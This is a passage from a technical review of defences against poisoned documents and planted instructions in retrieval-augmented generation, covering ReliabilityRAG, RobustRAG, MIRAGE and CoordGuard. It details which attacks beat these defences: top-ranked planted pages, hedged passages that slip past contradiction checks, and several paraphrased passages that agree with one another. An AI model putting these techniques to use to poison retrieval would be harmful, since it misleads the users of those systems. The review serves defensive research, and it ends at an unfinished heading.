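Mistral-7B did worse with the planted instruction at rank 10 than at rank 1, although a method that favors high-ranked documents should do worse at rank 1. Shen and colleagues suspect that this model gives most weight to whatever comes last in its prompt, so a planted document that survives the filter does more damage at rank 10. GPT-4o-mini showed the expected pattern and scored 70% with the instruction at rank 1 and 76% at rank 10.

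Since rank only breaks ties, it should matter most on questions with few useful documents, where one planted page can tie with one genuine page. The results for planted falsehoods fit this. In the TriviaQA lists, only 19% of the documents contained the correct answer, and moving the falsehood from rank 10 to rank 1 lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. In the Natural Questions lists, 31% of the documents contained the correct answer, and the same move lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

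An attacker who reaches rank 1 can therefore remove much of the method's advantage. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini and a falsehood at rank 1, ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG both scored 60.4%. AstuteRAG scored 66.4%, probably because it drew on the model's internal knowledge, which already included many of the answers.

### Several planted documents

Shen and colleagues also planted up to four instructions at the bottom of a list of ten. With four planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly using Mistral-7B, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG.

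For this test, they first replaced every document that lacked the correct answer with a rephrased copy of one that had it, so that existing noise would not obscure the effect of the attack. Each list therefore contained four planted documents and six genuine ones that all had the answer. On an ordinary list, the four planted documents would usually outnumber the two or three useful ones, and the method would fail by design. On the cleaned lists, a perfect contradiction check would have kept the six genuine documents every time, so the low accuracy must come at least partly from errors in the isolated answers or in the comparisons.

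The rephrased copies also point to a general weakness in ReliabilityRAG, which counts six copies of one press release as six documents. It has nothing like the copy detection that Dong and colleagues developed for online bookshops.

Rank still helped when uncleaned lists contained two planted documents with instructions. Chen and colleagues found that ReliabilityRAG's accuracy with a DeepSeek model fell from 75% to 59% when the planted documents were at ranks 1 and 2, but only to 72% when they were at ranks 9 and 10.

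### How much the contradiction check contributes

Shen and colleagues tested how much the method depends on its NLI model by reversing each contradiction result with a fixed probability. They ran Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, with one planted instruction.

| Results reversed | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 5 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 67 | 66 |
| 30% | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| 50% | 55 | 54 | 51 |

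ReliabilityRAG concludes that the method degrades gracefully, and these numbers support that. But when half of the results are reversed at random, each is as likely to be wrong as right, and the graph no longer contains any information about which documents contradict each other. Accuracy with the instruction at rank 10 was still 51%, against 12% for the undefended system, so most of the protection in this test must come from something other than detecting contradictions.

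A likely explanation is that a random graph still forces the system to discard documents. If only a few documents pass the "I don't know" filter, a single planted one is often discarded by chance, and the tie rule makes this more likely when the planted document ranks last. Chance would help much less against several planted documents, because all of them would have to be discarded. Shen and colleagues reversed the results only in tests with one planted document, so the experiment can't show how much a good NLI model matters when there are several.

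The table also suggests how noisy a 100-question test is. With the instruction at rank 10, accuracy was 60% with the NLI model intact and 66% with a tenth of its results reversed. Added errors are unlikely to improve accuracy, so differences of five or six points in these tests are weak evidence of a real effect.

The choice of NLI model seems to matter little. A second model gave 68% and 62% with the instruction at ranks 1 and 10, close to the original model's 68% and 60%. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 also had little effect, because the model's probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1.

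### The added delay

The method calls the answering model once per document and once more for the final answer. On a single A100, the median time per question with Mistral-7B rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. The isolated answers took 0.27 seconds, the NLI comparisons 0.03, and the search for the largest group less than 0.001.

Those times depend on running the isolated answers in a batch. Chen and colleagues measured 21 seconds per question with a DeepSeek model, compared with 2 seconds without the defense. The isolated answers took 20 of those 21 seconds, about as long as ten separate two-second calls. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller, faster model for the isolated answers, though they expect it to miss some subtler attacks.

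### Disputed questions

The method relies on genuine documents agreeing, but on many questions they don't. Suppose ten pages discuss whether a supplement improves sleep, and six report a benefit while four report none. The contradiction graph splits them into two groups, and the system discards the four. The answering model then receives only the six pages that agree, so nothing in its prompt indicates a dispute. Without the defense, the prompt would have included both sides.

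Medicine has many such cases. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found more than 5,400 pairs of medical documents with high contradiction scores, often on closely similar subjects. Models scored 18.2% lower on average when the retrieved documents included contradictory ones. Removing contradictions might raise these scores, but a patient may need to know that the evidence conflicts.

Changing facts cause a similar problem. Shortly after another country legalises same-sex marriage, most pages will still give the old number of countries where it is legal. The one page with the new number contradicts all of them, and the algorithm treats it the same way as a planted page.

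Attacks are also easier when genuine pages disagree. If nine genuine pages split evenly among three answers, a single planted page that supports one of them decides the outcome. Other questions have many answers that don't conflict. Ten pages might answer "Which phone should I buy?" differently, but an NLI model has little reason to call "the X is a good phone" and "the Y is a good phone" a contradiction, so a planted recommendation would pass the check along with the genuine ones. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker's product must stand out from what the genuine pages say, which is true when the question asks for the best-selling phone but not when it asks for suggestions.

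ReliabilityRAG lists cases with no consistent majority as a limitation, and says the algorithm would still favour the view of the highest-ranked documents. However, the algorithm's rules favour the view with the most documents and use rank only to break ties. For future work, the paper proposes checking whether there are several large groups of consistent documents, so that the system could summarise each view or ask the user what they meant.

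The contradiction graph alone can't distinguish a legitimate second view from a planted one. Four pages that report no benefit from a supplement produce the same edges as four pages planted by a competitor. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) treats this problem as a trade-off, since a good system should give several answers to an ambiguous question and still leave out misinformation. Its method assigns a language model to each document and has these models debate their answers over several rounds.

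### Long answers

NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences. *LegalWiz* (2025), which generates contradictory legal documents for testing, notes that the standard training sets lack the complexity of real documents. When the isolated answers are whole biographies, the classifier must give one label to two texts that may agree on twenty facts and differ on one. If it reports a contradiction, the system may discard a page that is almost entirely correct; otherwise, the system keeps the false fact.

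Shen and colleagues' good results on biographies are not conclusive, because their planted texts were short and promoted a single false answer. They say that complex long texts need more work. ReliabilityRAG may also reduce accuracy when no texts are planted. In Chen and colleagues' rerun under that condition with a DeepSeek model, biographies scored 70.6 for accuracy with ReliabilityRAG and 77.2 without it.

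One remedy is to compare sentences instead of whole answers. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) splits the retrieved pages into sentences and runs an NLI model on pairs from different pages that share enough words. Each sentence is scored mainly by how many others support it, with smaller additions for its website's quality and its page's retrieval score. The system removes sentences until the rest are largely consistent, and the model answers from those. If too many contradictions remain, or the sentences come from too few websites, the model answers from memory instead.

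Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that call for long answers, with errors inserted into half of the passages. GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score was 53.9 with ordinary RAG, 75.9 with no documents and 83.4 with MIRAGE. With errors in every passage, MIRAGE always rejected the documents and scored 78.0, close to the model's score with no documents. Answering from memory works only if the model already knows the subject, so it would help little with a question about last week's news.

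Two people also labelled 150 of the sentence pairs by hand, and their combined labels matched the NLI model's in 90.7% of cases. The model recognised 96.5% of the pairs in which one sentence supported the other, but only 71.4% of those in which it didn't. Counting support across many sentences can offset some of these mistakes. But the test altered each passage separately, so the false statements were unlikely to agree with each other. Eletter and colleagues warn that their system could rate misinformation as trustworthy if several sources repeat it.

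## ReliabilityRAG on long lists: sampling documents by rank

ReliabilityRAG's exhaustive search for the largest consistent group soon becomes too slow, because each extra document doubles the number of groups to check. Fifty documents have about 10^15 groups, and a computer checking a billion per second would take 13 days to answer one question. Shen and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm for long lists, which draws small random samples of documents, favouring high-ranked ones, and checks the answers from those samples against each other.

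An attacker gains much more from a top position in the second algorithm than in the first, because rank largely decides which documents the model reads instead of only breaking ties.

### What sampling saves

The 13-day figure applies only to trying every group. *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Independent Set* (2013) gives a method that takes about 1.2^n steps for n documents, ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly. That is about 9,000 steps for fifty documents, 80 million for a hundred and 6 × 10^15 for two hundred. Better software could therefore search fifty documents exactly, and the worst cases would become impractical only somewhere in the hundreds.

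Errors in the contradiction check are a stronger reason to sample. Fifty documents make 1,225 pairs, while the twenty samples that Shen and colleagues draw make only 190. If the NLI model wrongly labels 5% of genuine pairs as contradictions, fifty genuine documents would produce about 61 false contradictions, and twenty genuine samples would produce 9 or 10. The number of samples also stays the same as the list grows.

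With Mistral-7B, the median time per question was 1.32 seconds with sampling, compared with 0.25 seconds for an undefended system that reads all fifty documents at once. Generating answers from the samples took 0.38 seconds, the NLI comparisons 0.04 and the final answer 0.24, which together make up half of the total. The filter for irrelevant documents may account for some of the rest, if the model has to read all fifty documents one at a time.

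### Twenty samples of two

The algorithm has these steps:

1. Each document gets a weight that reflects its reliability. The weights add up to 1.
2. The system draws two documents at random, each with a probability equal to its weight, and the answering model answers the question from those two. It does this twenty times.
3. The system builds a contradiction graph from the twenty answers, with samples in place of documents, and finds the largest group of samples without a contradiction.
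4. If several groups tie, it prefers samples with higher-ranked documents, so a sample of documents 1 and 30 comes before a sample of documents 2 and 3.
5. The answering model writes the final answer from the documents in the selected samples.

Shen and colleagues had no reliability scores for their Google results, so they gave each rank 0.9 times the weight of the rank above. With fifty documents, the weight at rank i is

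w = 0.9^(i − 1) × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 0.1005 × 0.9^(i − 1).

Rank 1 has 10.1% of the total weight, rank 10 has 3.9%, rank 25 has 0.8% and rank 50 has 0.06%. The ranks came from the same re-ranker as in the ten-document tests, so these "reliability" weights mostly measured how well a text fitted the question.

For each question, the system makes forty draws and can draw the same document more than once. On average the draws reach about 19 different documents, so most of the fifty go unread in this part of the procedure. A document at rank 1 has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one sample. At rank 25 the chance is 28%, and at rank 50 it is 2%. A page at the bottom of the list, whether planted or good, therefore has little effect on the answer unless the system first removes many irrelevant pages above it.

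### The guarantee for sampling

Theorem 3 gives the conditions under which sampling is safe. Call a sample clean if it contains no planted document. Let η be the total weight of the planted documents, m the number of documents per sample and T the number of samples. Since the draws are independent, the chance that a sample is clean is

p = (1 − η)^m.

Suppose the contradiction step selects only clean samples with probability at least λ, provided that fewer than a share α of the samples contain a planted document. Theorem 3 says that if p > 1 − α and

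T ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − (1 − α))²),

then the whole procedure selects only clean samples with probability at least λ(1 − δ). The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a count of independent events is likely to stray from its average.

Shen and colleagues work through an example with a planted weight of 0.1, samples of two documents and α = 1/2. The chance of a clean sample is 0.9² = 0.81. With twenty samples, the chance of too few clean ones is at most

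e^(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.021,

so enough samples are clean with probability at least 97.9%. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious here. An exact calculation gives a 99.8% chance that more than half of the samples are clean.

Shen and colleagues describe the 97.9% as the probability of a robust answer, but that also requires λ = 1, which means the contradiction step never fails when most samples are clean. Theorem 2 guarantees this only if the NLI model makes no mistakes. Theorem 1 allows mistakes, but it covers only cases where at most a fifth of the items are bad. With α = 1/5, the chance of a clean sample must be above 0.8. At 0.81, which barely meets that condition, the formula requires about 15,000 samples to bring δ down to 5%. The 97.9% is therefore best read as the probability of drawing mostly clean samples.

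With α = 1/2 and two documents per sample, the theorem requires the planted documents to have less than 29.3% of the weight, because (1 − 0.293)² is one half. The limit would be 50% for samples of one document and about 21% for samples of three. But a larger sample is more likely to include a useful page, and some questions require facts from two pages.

### Forty per cent of the documents, four per cent of the weight

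The same formula gives very different results for attacks on different parts of a fifty-document list. The last column shows the theorem's minimum chance that enough of the twenty samples are clean.

| Planted documents | Share of weight | Chance that a sample is clean | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.1% | 81% | 97.8% |
| Ranks 31 to 50 | 3.7% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Ranks 1 to 5 | 41.2% | 35% | none |

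The top-ranked document has more than two and a half times the combined weight of the last twenty. An attacker who controls the top four positions exceeds the 29.3% limit, while one who starts from the bottom needs 39 of the fifty documents to exceed it. If the attacker controls just the top three, the condition still holds, but the guaranteed minimum is only about 3%.

Shen and colleagues report decent performance with 40% of the passages corrupted. In that test, they planted instructions in up to twenty of fifty documents, always at the lowest ranks. The rank weights gave those twenty documents less than 4% of the total, so on average only one or two of ReliabilityRAG's twenty samples would have included any of them. RobustRAG, the rival method in the test, gives every document an equal vote, so the same twenty documents had 40% of its votes.

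Testing the lowest ranks is fair if they really are the easiest to capture, but the result does not carry over to an attacker who controls 40% of the documents regardless of rank. Twenty documents scattered at random would have 40% of the weight on average, a sample would be clean only about 36% of the time, and the theorem would give no guarantee. Shen and colleagues again used cleaned lists, so the filter for irrelevant documents had little to remove, and the weights stayed close to those in the table.

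### Results with fifty documents

In their main tests, Shen and colleagues used uncleaned lists and planted one document at rank 1, 25 or 50. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 500 questions from Natural Questions when the planted document contained an instruction. Llama3.2-3B is a small open-weight model from Meta.

| Model | Method | None planted | Rank 1 | Rank 25 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
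| Mistral-7B | No defence | 60.8 | 40.4 | 20.6 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 47.4 | 46.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 62.8 | 51.6 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | No defence | 55.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RobustRAG | 53.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | ReliabilityRAG | 58.0 | 50.4 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No defence | 65.4 | 30.2 | 55.2 | 49.4 |
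| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 63.4 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 68.6 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

With the planted document at rank 25 or 50, ReliabilityRAG did best with every model and lost at most four points compared with the clean lists. At rank 1 it lost between seven and eleven points. RobustRAG lost hardly any, because it does not use rank. So at rank 1 the two methods scored about the same with GPT-4o-mini, and RobustRAG was slightly ahead with Llama3.2-3B.

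On the biography task, the defence lowered Mistral-7B's score when the instruction was at rank 1, from 67.9 out of 100 without ReliabilityRAG to 57.5 with it. Without the defence, the model probably ignored most of the first document, because it seems to favour the end of the prompt. Sampling puts that document into short prompts with one other document, where the model is more likely to follow the instruction. When the instruction was at rank 50, ReliabilityRAG raised the score from 9.6 to 64.2.

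Moving from ten documents to fifty helped little on clean lists. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by two or three points with Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini and fell by two with Llama3.2-3B. The longer list also made a top-ranked attack more damaging in some cases. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and the attacker's instruction at rank 1, the ten-document algorithm scored 68% and the sampling algorithm scored 54%. When Shen and colleagues repeated the fifty-document test five times, accuracy averaged about 48% with the instruction at rank 1 and about 67% with it at rank 50. Random sampling adds to the noise of a 100-question test.

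To rule out errors in GPT-4o's grading, Shen and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA that a program could mark, with four wrong options per question. ReliabilityRAG again did better when the instruction was further down the list, scoring 70% at rank 1, 77% at rank 25 and 79% at rank 50. RobustRAG scored between 55% and 67%.

### Why rank 1 is worse than the theorem suggests

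In a separate repeated test, Shen and colleagues counted how often the planted document was in the selected set. It was there in 61.4% of questions when placed at rank 1, 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. Rank 1 has about a tenth of the weight, as in the worked example, so with a perfect contradiction check the rank 1 figure should have been about 2% or less.

The main reason is that the worked example assumes fifty useful documents. In the real lists, most documents lacked the answer, so the "I don't know" filter can remove many of them. A planted document always appears to answer the question, so it passes the filter and gets a larger share of the remaining weight.

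A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the filter keeps exactly those genuine documents that contain the correct answer, that these are spread evenly over the ranks, and that each keeps its original weight before the system rescales the weights to add up to 1. On RealtimeQA, 26% of the documents contained the answer. The genuine documents would then have a weight of about 0.26 × 0.90 = 0.234, and the planted one's share would be

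0.1005 / (0.1005 + 0.234) ≈ 30%.

This is just over the 29.3% limit, so a single planted page would void the guarantee. The next table shows the same calculation for the other question sets, alongside GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when the planted document contained a falsehood.

| Question set | Documents with the answer | Planted share at rank 1 (estimate) | Accuracy, planted at rank 50 | Accuracy, planted at rank 1 |
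|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 31% | 26% | 68.0 | 63.6 |
| RealtimeQA | 26% | 30% | 76 | 64 |
| TriviaQA | 19% | 37% | 74.6 | 59.6 |

A falsehood at rank 1 clearly does more damage when useful documents are scarcer, with the loss growing from about 4 points to 15. Three question sets are too few to prove the explanation, and the true shares of useful documents are probably lower than these estimates, since the re-ranker should have put more of the useful documents near the top.

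The tie rule adds to the advantage that a planted document at rank 1 already has in the sampling. A sample that contains document 1 comes first in the order, so when a clean group and a group with the planted document are equally large, the group with the planted document usually wins.

A third reason is that a sample can hold one planted and one genuine document. If the model answers correctly from such a pair, the answer contradicts nothing, and the planted document goes into the final prompt with the genuine one. Under the theorem this is a failure, though it may do no harm. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the attack success rate was only about 22% with an instruction at rank 1, and about 1% at rank 50. The rate at rank 1 was still higher than RobustRAG's or AstuteRAG's.

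At the bottom of the list, a planted document is excluded mainly because it is rarely sampled. Even before the contradiction check, a document at rank 50 has only about a 2% chance of being in any sample. The check contributes more at rank 25, where a document has at least a 28% chance of being in a sample but the planted one was selected in 12.3% of questions.

### Spreading the weight more evenly

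An operator can reduce the top rank's influence by changing the weights. Shen and colleagues tried weights that fall linearly with rank instead of by 10% at each rank. Accuracy rose slightly when the attack was at rank 1 and fell slightly when it was at rank 25 or 50.

If the line reaches zero at about rank 50, rank 1 has 4% of the weight, the first five ranks have 19% and the last twenty have 16%. All three are below the 29.3% limit, so the theorem would cover every attack in the earlier table. However, an attacker at the bottom of the list would need only 28 documents instead of 39 to exceed the limit.

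Drawing more samples helps only if the planted document's weight is low enough. In Shen and colleagues' tests, accuracy generally rose with the number of samples when the planted document was at rank 25 or 50, but hardly at all when it was at rank 1. The theorem's logic accounts for this, because drawing more samples makes it more certain that the majority drawn will match the majority of all possible samples, whether that majority is clean or contains the planted document. Putting more documents in each sample generally lowered accuracy when the planted document was at rank 1 or 25, because each sample was more likely to include it.

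### Planted documents written for this defence

Shen and colleagues also tested an attack that, unlike those described so far, tries to evade the contradiction check. The planted document leads the model to a hedged answer, which the NLI model rarely flags as contradicting anything. The system selected this document for 72.4% of questions, more often than the ordinary planted document, but accuracy did not fall. Apparently, an answer vague enough to avoid contradiction does little to push the model towards a particular false answer.

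That is reassuring for quiz questions, where a vague hint can't easily displace a definite fact, but less so when a company wants its product to appear in a search overview. This attacker may only need a mention next to the right answer, which wouldn't change the measured accuracy. A fuller test would count how often the product appears.

Sampling also offers some protection against the untested attack in which a document is harmless when the model reads it alone but harmful when the model reads it with others. Most samples contain two different documents, so some of the harm would appear in the sample answers, before the final answer. But the final prompt can be much longer than a sample, so a document that is harmful only in long prompts could pass every comparison of sample answers. Theorem 3 does not cover that case.

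A later defence, *PRA-RAG*, also samples combinations of retrieved texts, but it turns them into lists of numbers, as a retriever does, instead of checking answers for contradictions. It then uses their relative positions to find a subset that poisoned texts have not shifted. It has its own proven limit on how far poisoned texts can change the result. Comparing positions avoids the NLI model's weakness with hedged answers, but a false text can be worded much like a true one, so distance between texts may be a weak sign of falsehood.

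### Weights outside web search

Company archives and collections of scientific papers have no Google ranking, so Shen and colleagues suggest other signals. For papers, these include citation counts, the author's reputation and the place of publication. For company files, they include how often people open a document and when someone last updated it. Shen and colleagues did not test any of these signals.

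Citation counts are easy to get, but the evidence that they track reliability is mixed. *Pandora's Box* describes a study of three projects that repeated published experiments. In psychology, only 39% of the repeats gave a significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. In economics and in the journals *Nature* and *Science*, about 60% of the findings replicated. Across the three projects, papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict which psychology findings will replicate.

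In systems biology the relation is reversed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that between 2013 and 2020, papers with reproducible models received 3.4 more citations on average than papers without them, a difference of about 30%. That is still small compared with the usual variation in citations between papers. In psychology, for example, nearly 40% of papers receive five citations or fewer in their first three years, while about one in a hundred receives more than fifty.

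This spread is dangerous for a method that samples documents by weight. If one paper in a list of fifty has 100 citations and each of the others has four, weights proportional to citations would give the first paper 34% of the total. If that paper is wrong, its weight alone exceeds the theorem's limit, even without an attacker. An operator could narrow the gap by using the logarithm of the citation count.

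Company files have different problems. A much-read policy can be years out of date, and anyone with editing rights may be able to change a file's last-updated date by saving it again.

The reliability scores that RA-RAG estimates could also serve as weights, and they would spread the draws much more evenly. A page from a source with a score of 0.9 would be three times as likely to be drawn as one from a source with a score of 0.3, whereas the rank weights make the first page about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the fiftieth. A single planted page would then have little influence wherever it ranked, but twenty would be a serious threat even at the bottom of the list, unless their sources had very low scores.

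## Planted passages that agree with one another

Every consistency check described so far works only while planted passages are a minority, either of the useful pages or of the sampling weight. Even a tiny share of the collection can become a majority of the evidence, because the answering model receives only the passages the retriever selects. In a collection of 2.7 million passages, the size of the one Zou and colleagues attacked, three planted passages are about one in 900,000. If all three reach a list of five, they make up 60% of the model's evidence, and they all support the same answer.

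In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu measure how often this happens and how well RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG defend against it. They also propose a defence, CoordGuard, that treats close agreement as a warning sign.

### How three passages become a majority

For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short encyclopedia-style passages supporting it in different words. The experimenters mixed these with fifty ordinary passages found by a keyword search. A neural retriever ranked the mixture, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the top five. Over four runs, at least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%.

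These rates are high partly because the planted passages bypassed the keyword search. In a second test, they had to rank in the search like any other text. At least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, but all three did in only 19.9%. When the undefended model received at least one, it still gave the attacker's answer 51.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% in the main test. The search therefore gave little protection except in the 23.4% of cases where it kept out every planted passage.

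### Voting against one, two or three planted passages

Li, Guo and Xu calculate attack success only over cases in which at least one planted passage reached the top five. On that measure, the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time with no defence and 51.2% of the time against both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. The two methods also lowered clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. The model scored 15.5% with no documents, so the defences removed nearly two thirds of the accuracy that retrieval had added, while reducing attack success by about six points.

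The average hides a sharp change between one planted passage and two. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Planted passages in the top five | No defence | RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 59.1 |

The first column of results comes from a controlled test in which only the number of planted passages changed. The second comes from the main results, which the experimenters sorted by how many planted passages had got through. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but voting clearly helps against one planted passage and does almost nothing against two.

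Two planted passages out of five can outnumber the passages that contain the correct answer, because the other three rarely all contain it. In the Natural Questions lists that Shen and colleagues used, 31% of documents did. At that rate, the chance that at least two of the other three contain the correct answer is only about 23%. In the remaining cases, more passages support the planted answer than the correct one.

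The comparison is harsh on the two defences. The experimenters reduced both to the same vote on short answers, so the test can't show what RobustRAG's keywords or ReliabilityRAG's graded contradiction scores would have added. Three planted passages out of five also fall outside both methods' guarantees, and Li, Guo and Xu say their results do not challenge those guarantees.

The list was also short. In a single run with twenty passages, three of them planted, attack success was 20.5% with RobustRAG and 51.7% without it. Answers from genuine passages are more likely to outnumber three planted ones in a longer list, although an attacker can plant more. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which tests a newer defence based on consensus in the model's internal states, also varied the list from 8 to 18 documents. It used only one planted document, so it doesn't show how much a longer list helps against several.

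### A partial replication

The RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG teams do not appear to have published a reply. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival defence, comes closest to a replication. It tested both methods on lists of ten passages, of which three or five were planted. The table gives attack success on Natural Questions in per cent.

| Method | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
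|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22 | 40 | 68 | 80 |
| RobustRAG | 24 | 30 | 30 | 76 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14 | 37 | 14 | 30 |
| GuardRAG | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

As in the first experiment, attack success rose when more passages were planted, here five instead of three. This held for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG with both models, on this question set and two others. But the two methods no longer performed alike, and ReliabilityRAG gave Llama-2-13B substantial protection even when half of the passages in the list were false.

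The results were worse with GPT-4o. On HotpotQA with five planted passages, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 30% with no defence. A likely reason is that a strong model given both genuine and planted passages can fall back on what it learned in training, but the filter removes the genuine passages if the planted ones form the largest consistent group.

### Why deleting copies is not enough

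Since the planted passages all support one answer, one defense is to delete near-copies. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested this on groups of six planted passages. A filter that compares words caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the groups with varied wording.

Planted passages also mislead the model more often when their wording varies. Lee and Kim put six planted passages in a list of ten, along with two that supported the correct answer and two others. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the six were near-identical and to 22.8% when their wording varied. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition alone sways models. A model may be more likely to discount six copies of a hundred-word passage than a short claim that appears twice.

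The copies still hurt accuracy. With them in the list, the model answered 16.4% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than with the varied passages. It mostly declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither the correct one nor the planted one.

A filter that compares meaning catches more. But when it was set strictly enough to flag 98.6% of the varied groups, it also flagged 12.1% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs, so the filter would flag five or six pairs.

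### CoordGuard: removing the tightest group

CoordGuard also compares meaning, but it looks for passages that are close to the question as well as to each other. An attacker needs both properties, because the passages must rank highly and must support the same answer. It works as follows:

1. The system calculates how similar the passages are to the question and to each other, in the same way as a neural retriever.
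2. For each pair of passages, the system multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question.
3. It finds the median of these products and how far a typical pair lies from that median. It links every pair that is above the median by more than this typical distance.
4. Linked passages form groups. If there are none, all the passages go to the answering model.
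5. Each group gets a score: the average similarity within the group, times its average similarity to the question, times the logarithm of one plus its size.
6. The system deletes the group with the highest score. It does this either always or only when the score is above a threshold.

Suppose a list has three planted passages and two genuine ones, A and B. The similarity to the question is 0.85 for each planted passage, 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B.

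| Pair | Similarity to each other | Lower similarity to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted passages | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| Planted passage and A | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.600 |
| Planted passage and B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.490 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.420 |

There are ten pairs, because each of the first three rows stands for three pairs. The median product is 0.60, and the typical distance from it is 0.11. The product for each pair of planted passages is 0.165 above the median, so the system links them. It links no other pairs, so the three planted passages form the only group, with a score of about 1.06.

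The calculation does not test whether a passage is true. If those three passages were accurate paragraphs from one good encyclopedia article, every number would be the same, and the system would delete them.

An operator sets the threshold by running the system on questions with no planted passages and recording the scores. In the main version, 80% of those questions score below the threshold. The table compares the settings using percentages. Contriever and e5 are two neural networks that turn text into numbers.

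| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| CoordGuard, always deleting, with e5 | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| CoordGuard, always deleting, with Contriever | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| CoordGuard, deleting above the threshold, with Contriever | 31.5 | 33.1 |

Always deleting with e5 gives the strongest protection, but its clean accuracy is less than four points above that of a model with no documents. The threshold keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and still prevents over two fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Part of the gap between these two settings comes from their use of different networks. When both use Contriever, adding the threshold raises clean accuracy by about 6 points and attack success by 12.

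A control test shows that it matters which passages are deleted, not just how many. When the experimenters deleted the same number of passages at random, attack success was 46.9%, compared with 13.8% for CoordGuard on the same questions. Deleting the largest group did about as well as using the full score, with attack success at 14.4%.

CoordGuard works better against several planted passages than against one, roughly the reverse of voting. In the controlled test, attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. A single planted passage has no other planted passage to resemble, so the system deletes it only if it happens to resemble an honest one.

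A defense can stop many attacks without producing as many correct answers. Among 1,945 cases in which the undefended model had given the attacker's answer, always deleting led to the correct answer in 21.0%, the attacker's answer in 12.2%, some other wrong answer in 60.8%, and no answer in the rest.

These results give a rough estimate of when the defence is worth using. Always deleting with e5 lowers accuracy by 13.6 points on clean questions and raises it by 4.2 points on attacked ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if attackers had reached more than about three quarters of all questions. Using the threshold lowers accuracy by 1.3 points on clean questions and raises it by 5.4 on attacked ones, so it would help once attackers had reached more than about one fifth. An operator who fears a deliberate falsehood more than an ordinary mistake would use the defence at lower attack rates.

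### Why honest passages are removed too

Always deleting affected 90% of clean questions and removed about half of the five passages on average. This is largely because of step 3. By definition, half of all pairs lie at least the typical distance from the median. Roughly half of those are above it, so two or three of the ten pairs in an ordinary list usually qualify for a link.

CoordGuard can delete the answer when only one source contains it. Suppose only one article gives the population of a village, and the retriever returns two paragraphs from it along with three passages about other villages. The two useful paragraphs resemble both each other and the question, so CoordGuard deletes them. For 80% of the clean questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy, all the supporting passages came from one source and were in the deleted group. Near-copies accounted for only 1%, so deleting duplicates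 first would hardly help.

On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one document, clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, while attack success fell from 73.5% to 30.9%.

GuardRAG has the same weakness. It groups ten passages by similarity, then uses a score much like CoordGuard's to choose one group of at least three to delete. When Jiao and colleagues gave it honest passages that repeated the correct answer in different words, it deleted 35.6% of the honest passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on ordinary clean lists.

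No threshold can fully separate honest groups of passages from planted ones, because their scores overlap. At a setting where CoordGuard deleted passages for 10% of clean questions, it deleted them for only 51% of attacked ones.

Another option is to replace the deleted passages with relevant ones from further down the keyword search's results. In the same 1,945 cases, this raised the share of correct answers from 21.0% to 40.2%. It also raised accuracy on clean questions that had lost a group of passages. But in the main test those lower results contained no planted passages, because the experimenters added the false passages only after the keyword search. When they added the deleted passages to the possible replacements, the replacement step restored them.

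### Attackers who avoid a tight group

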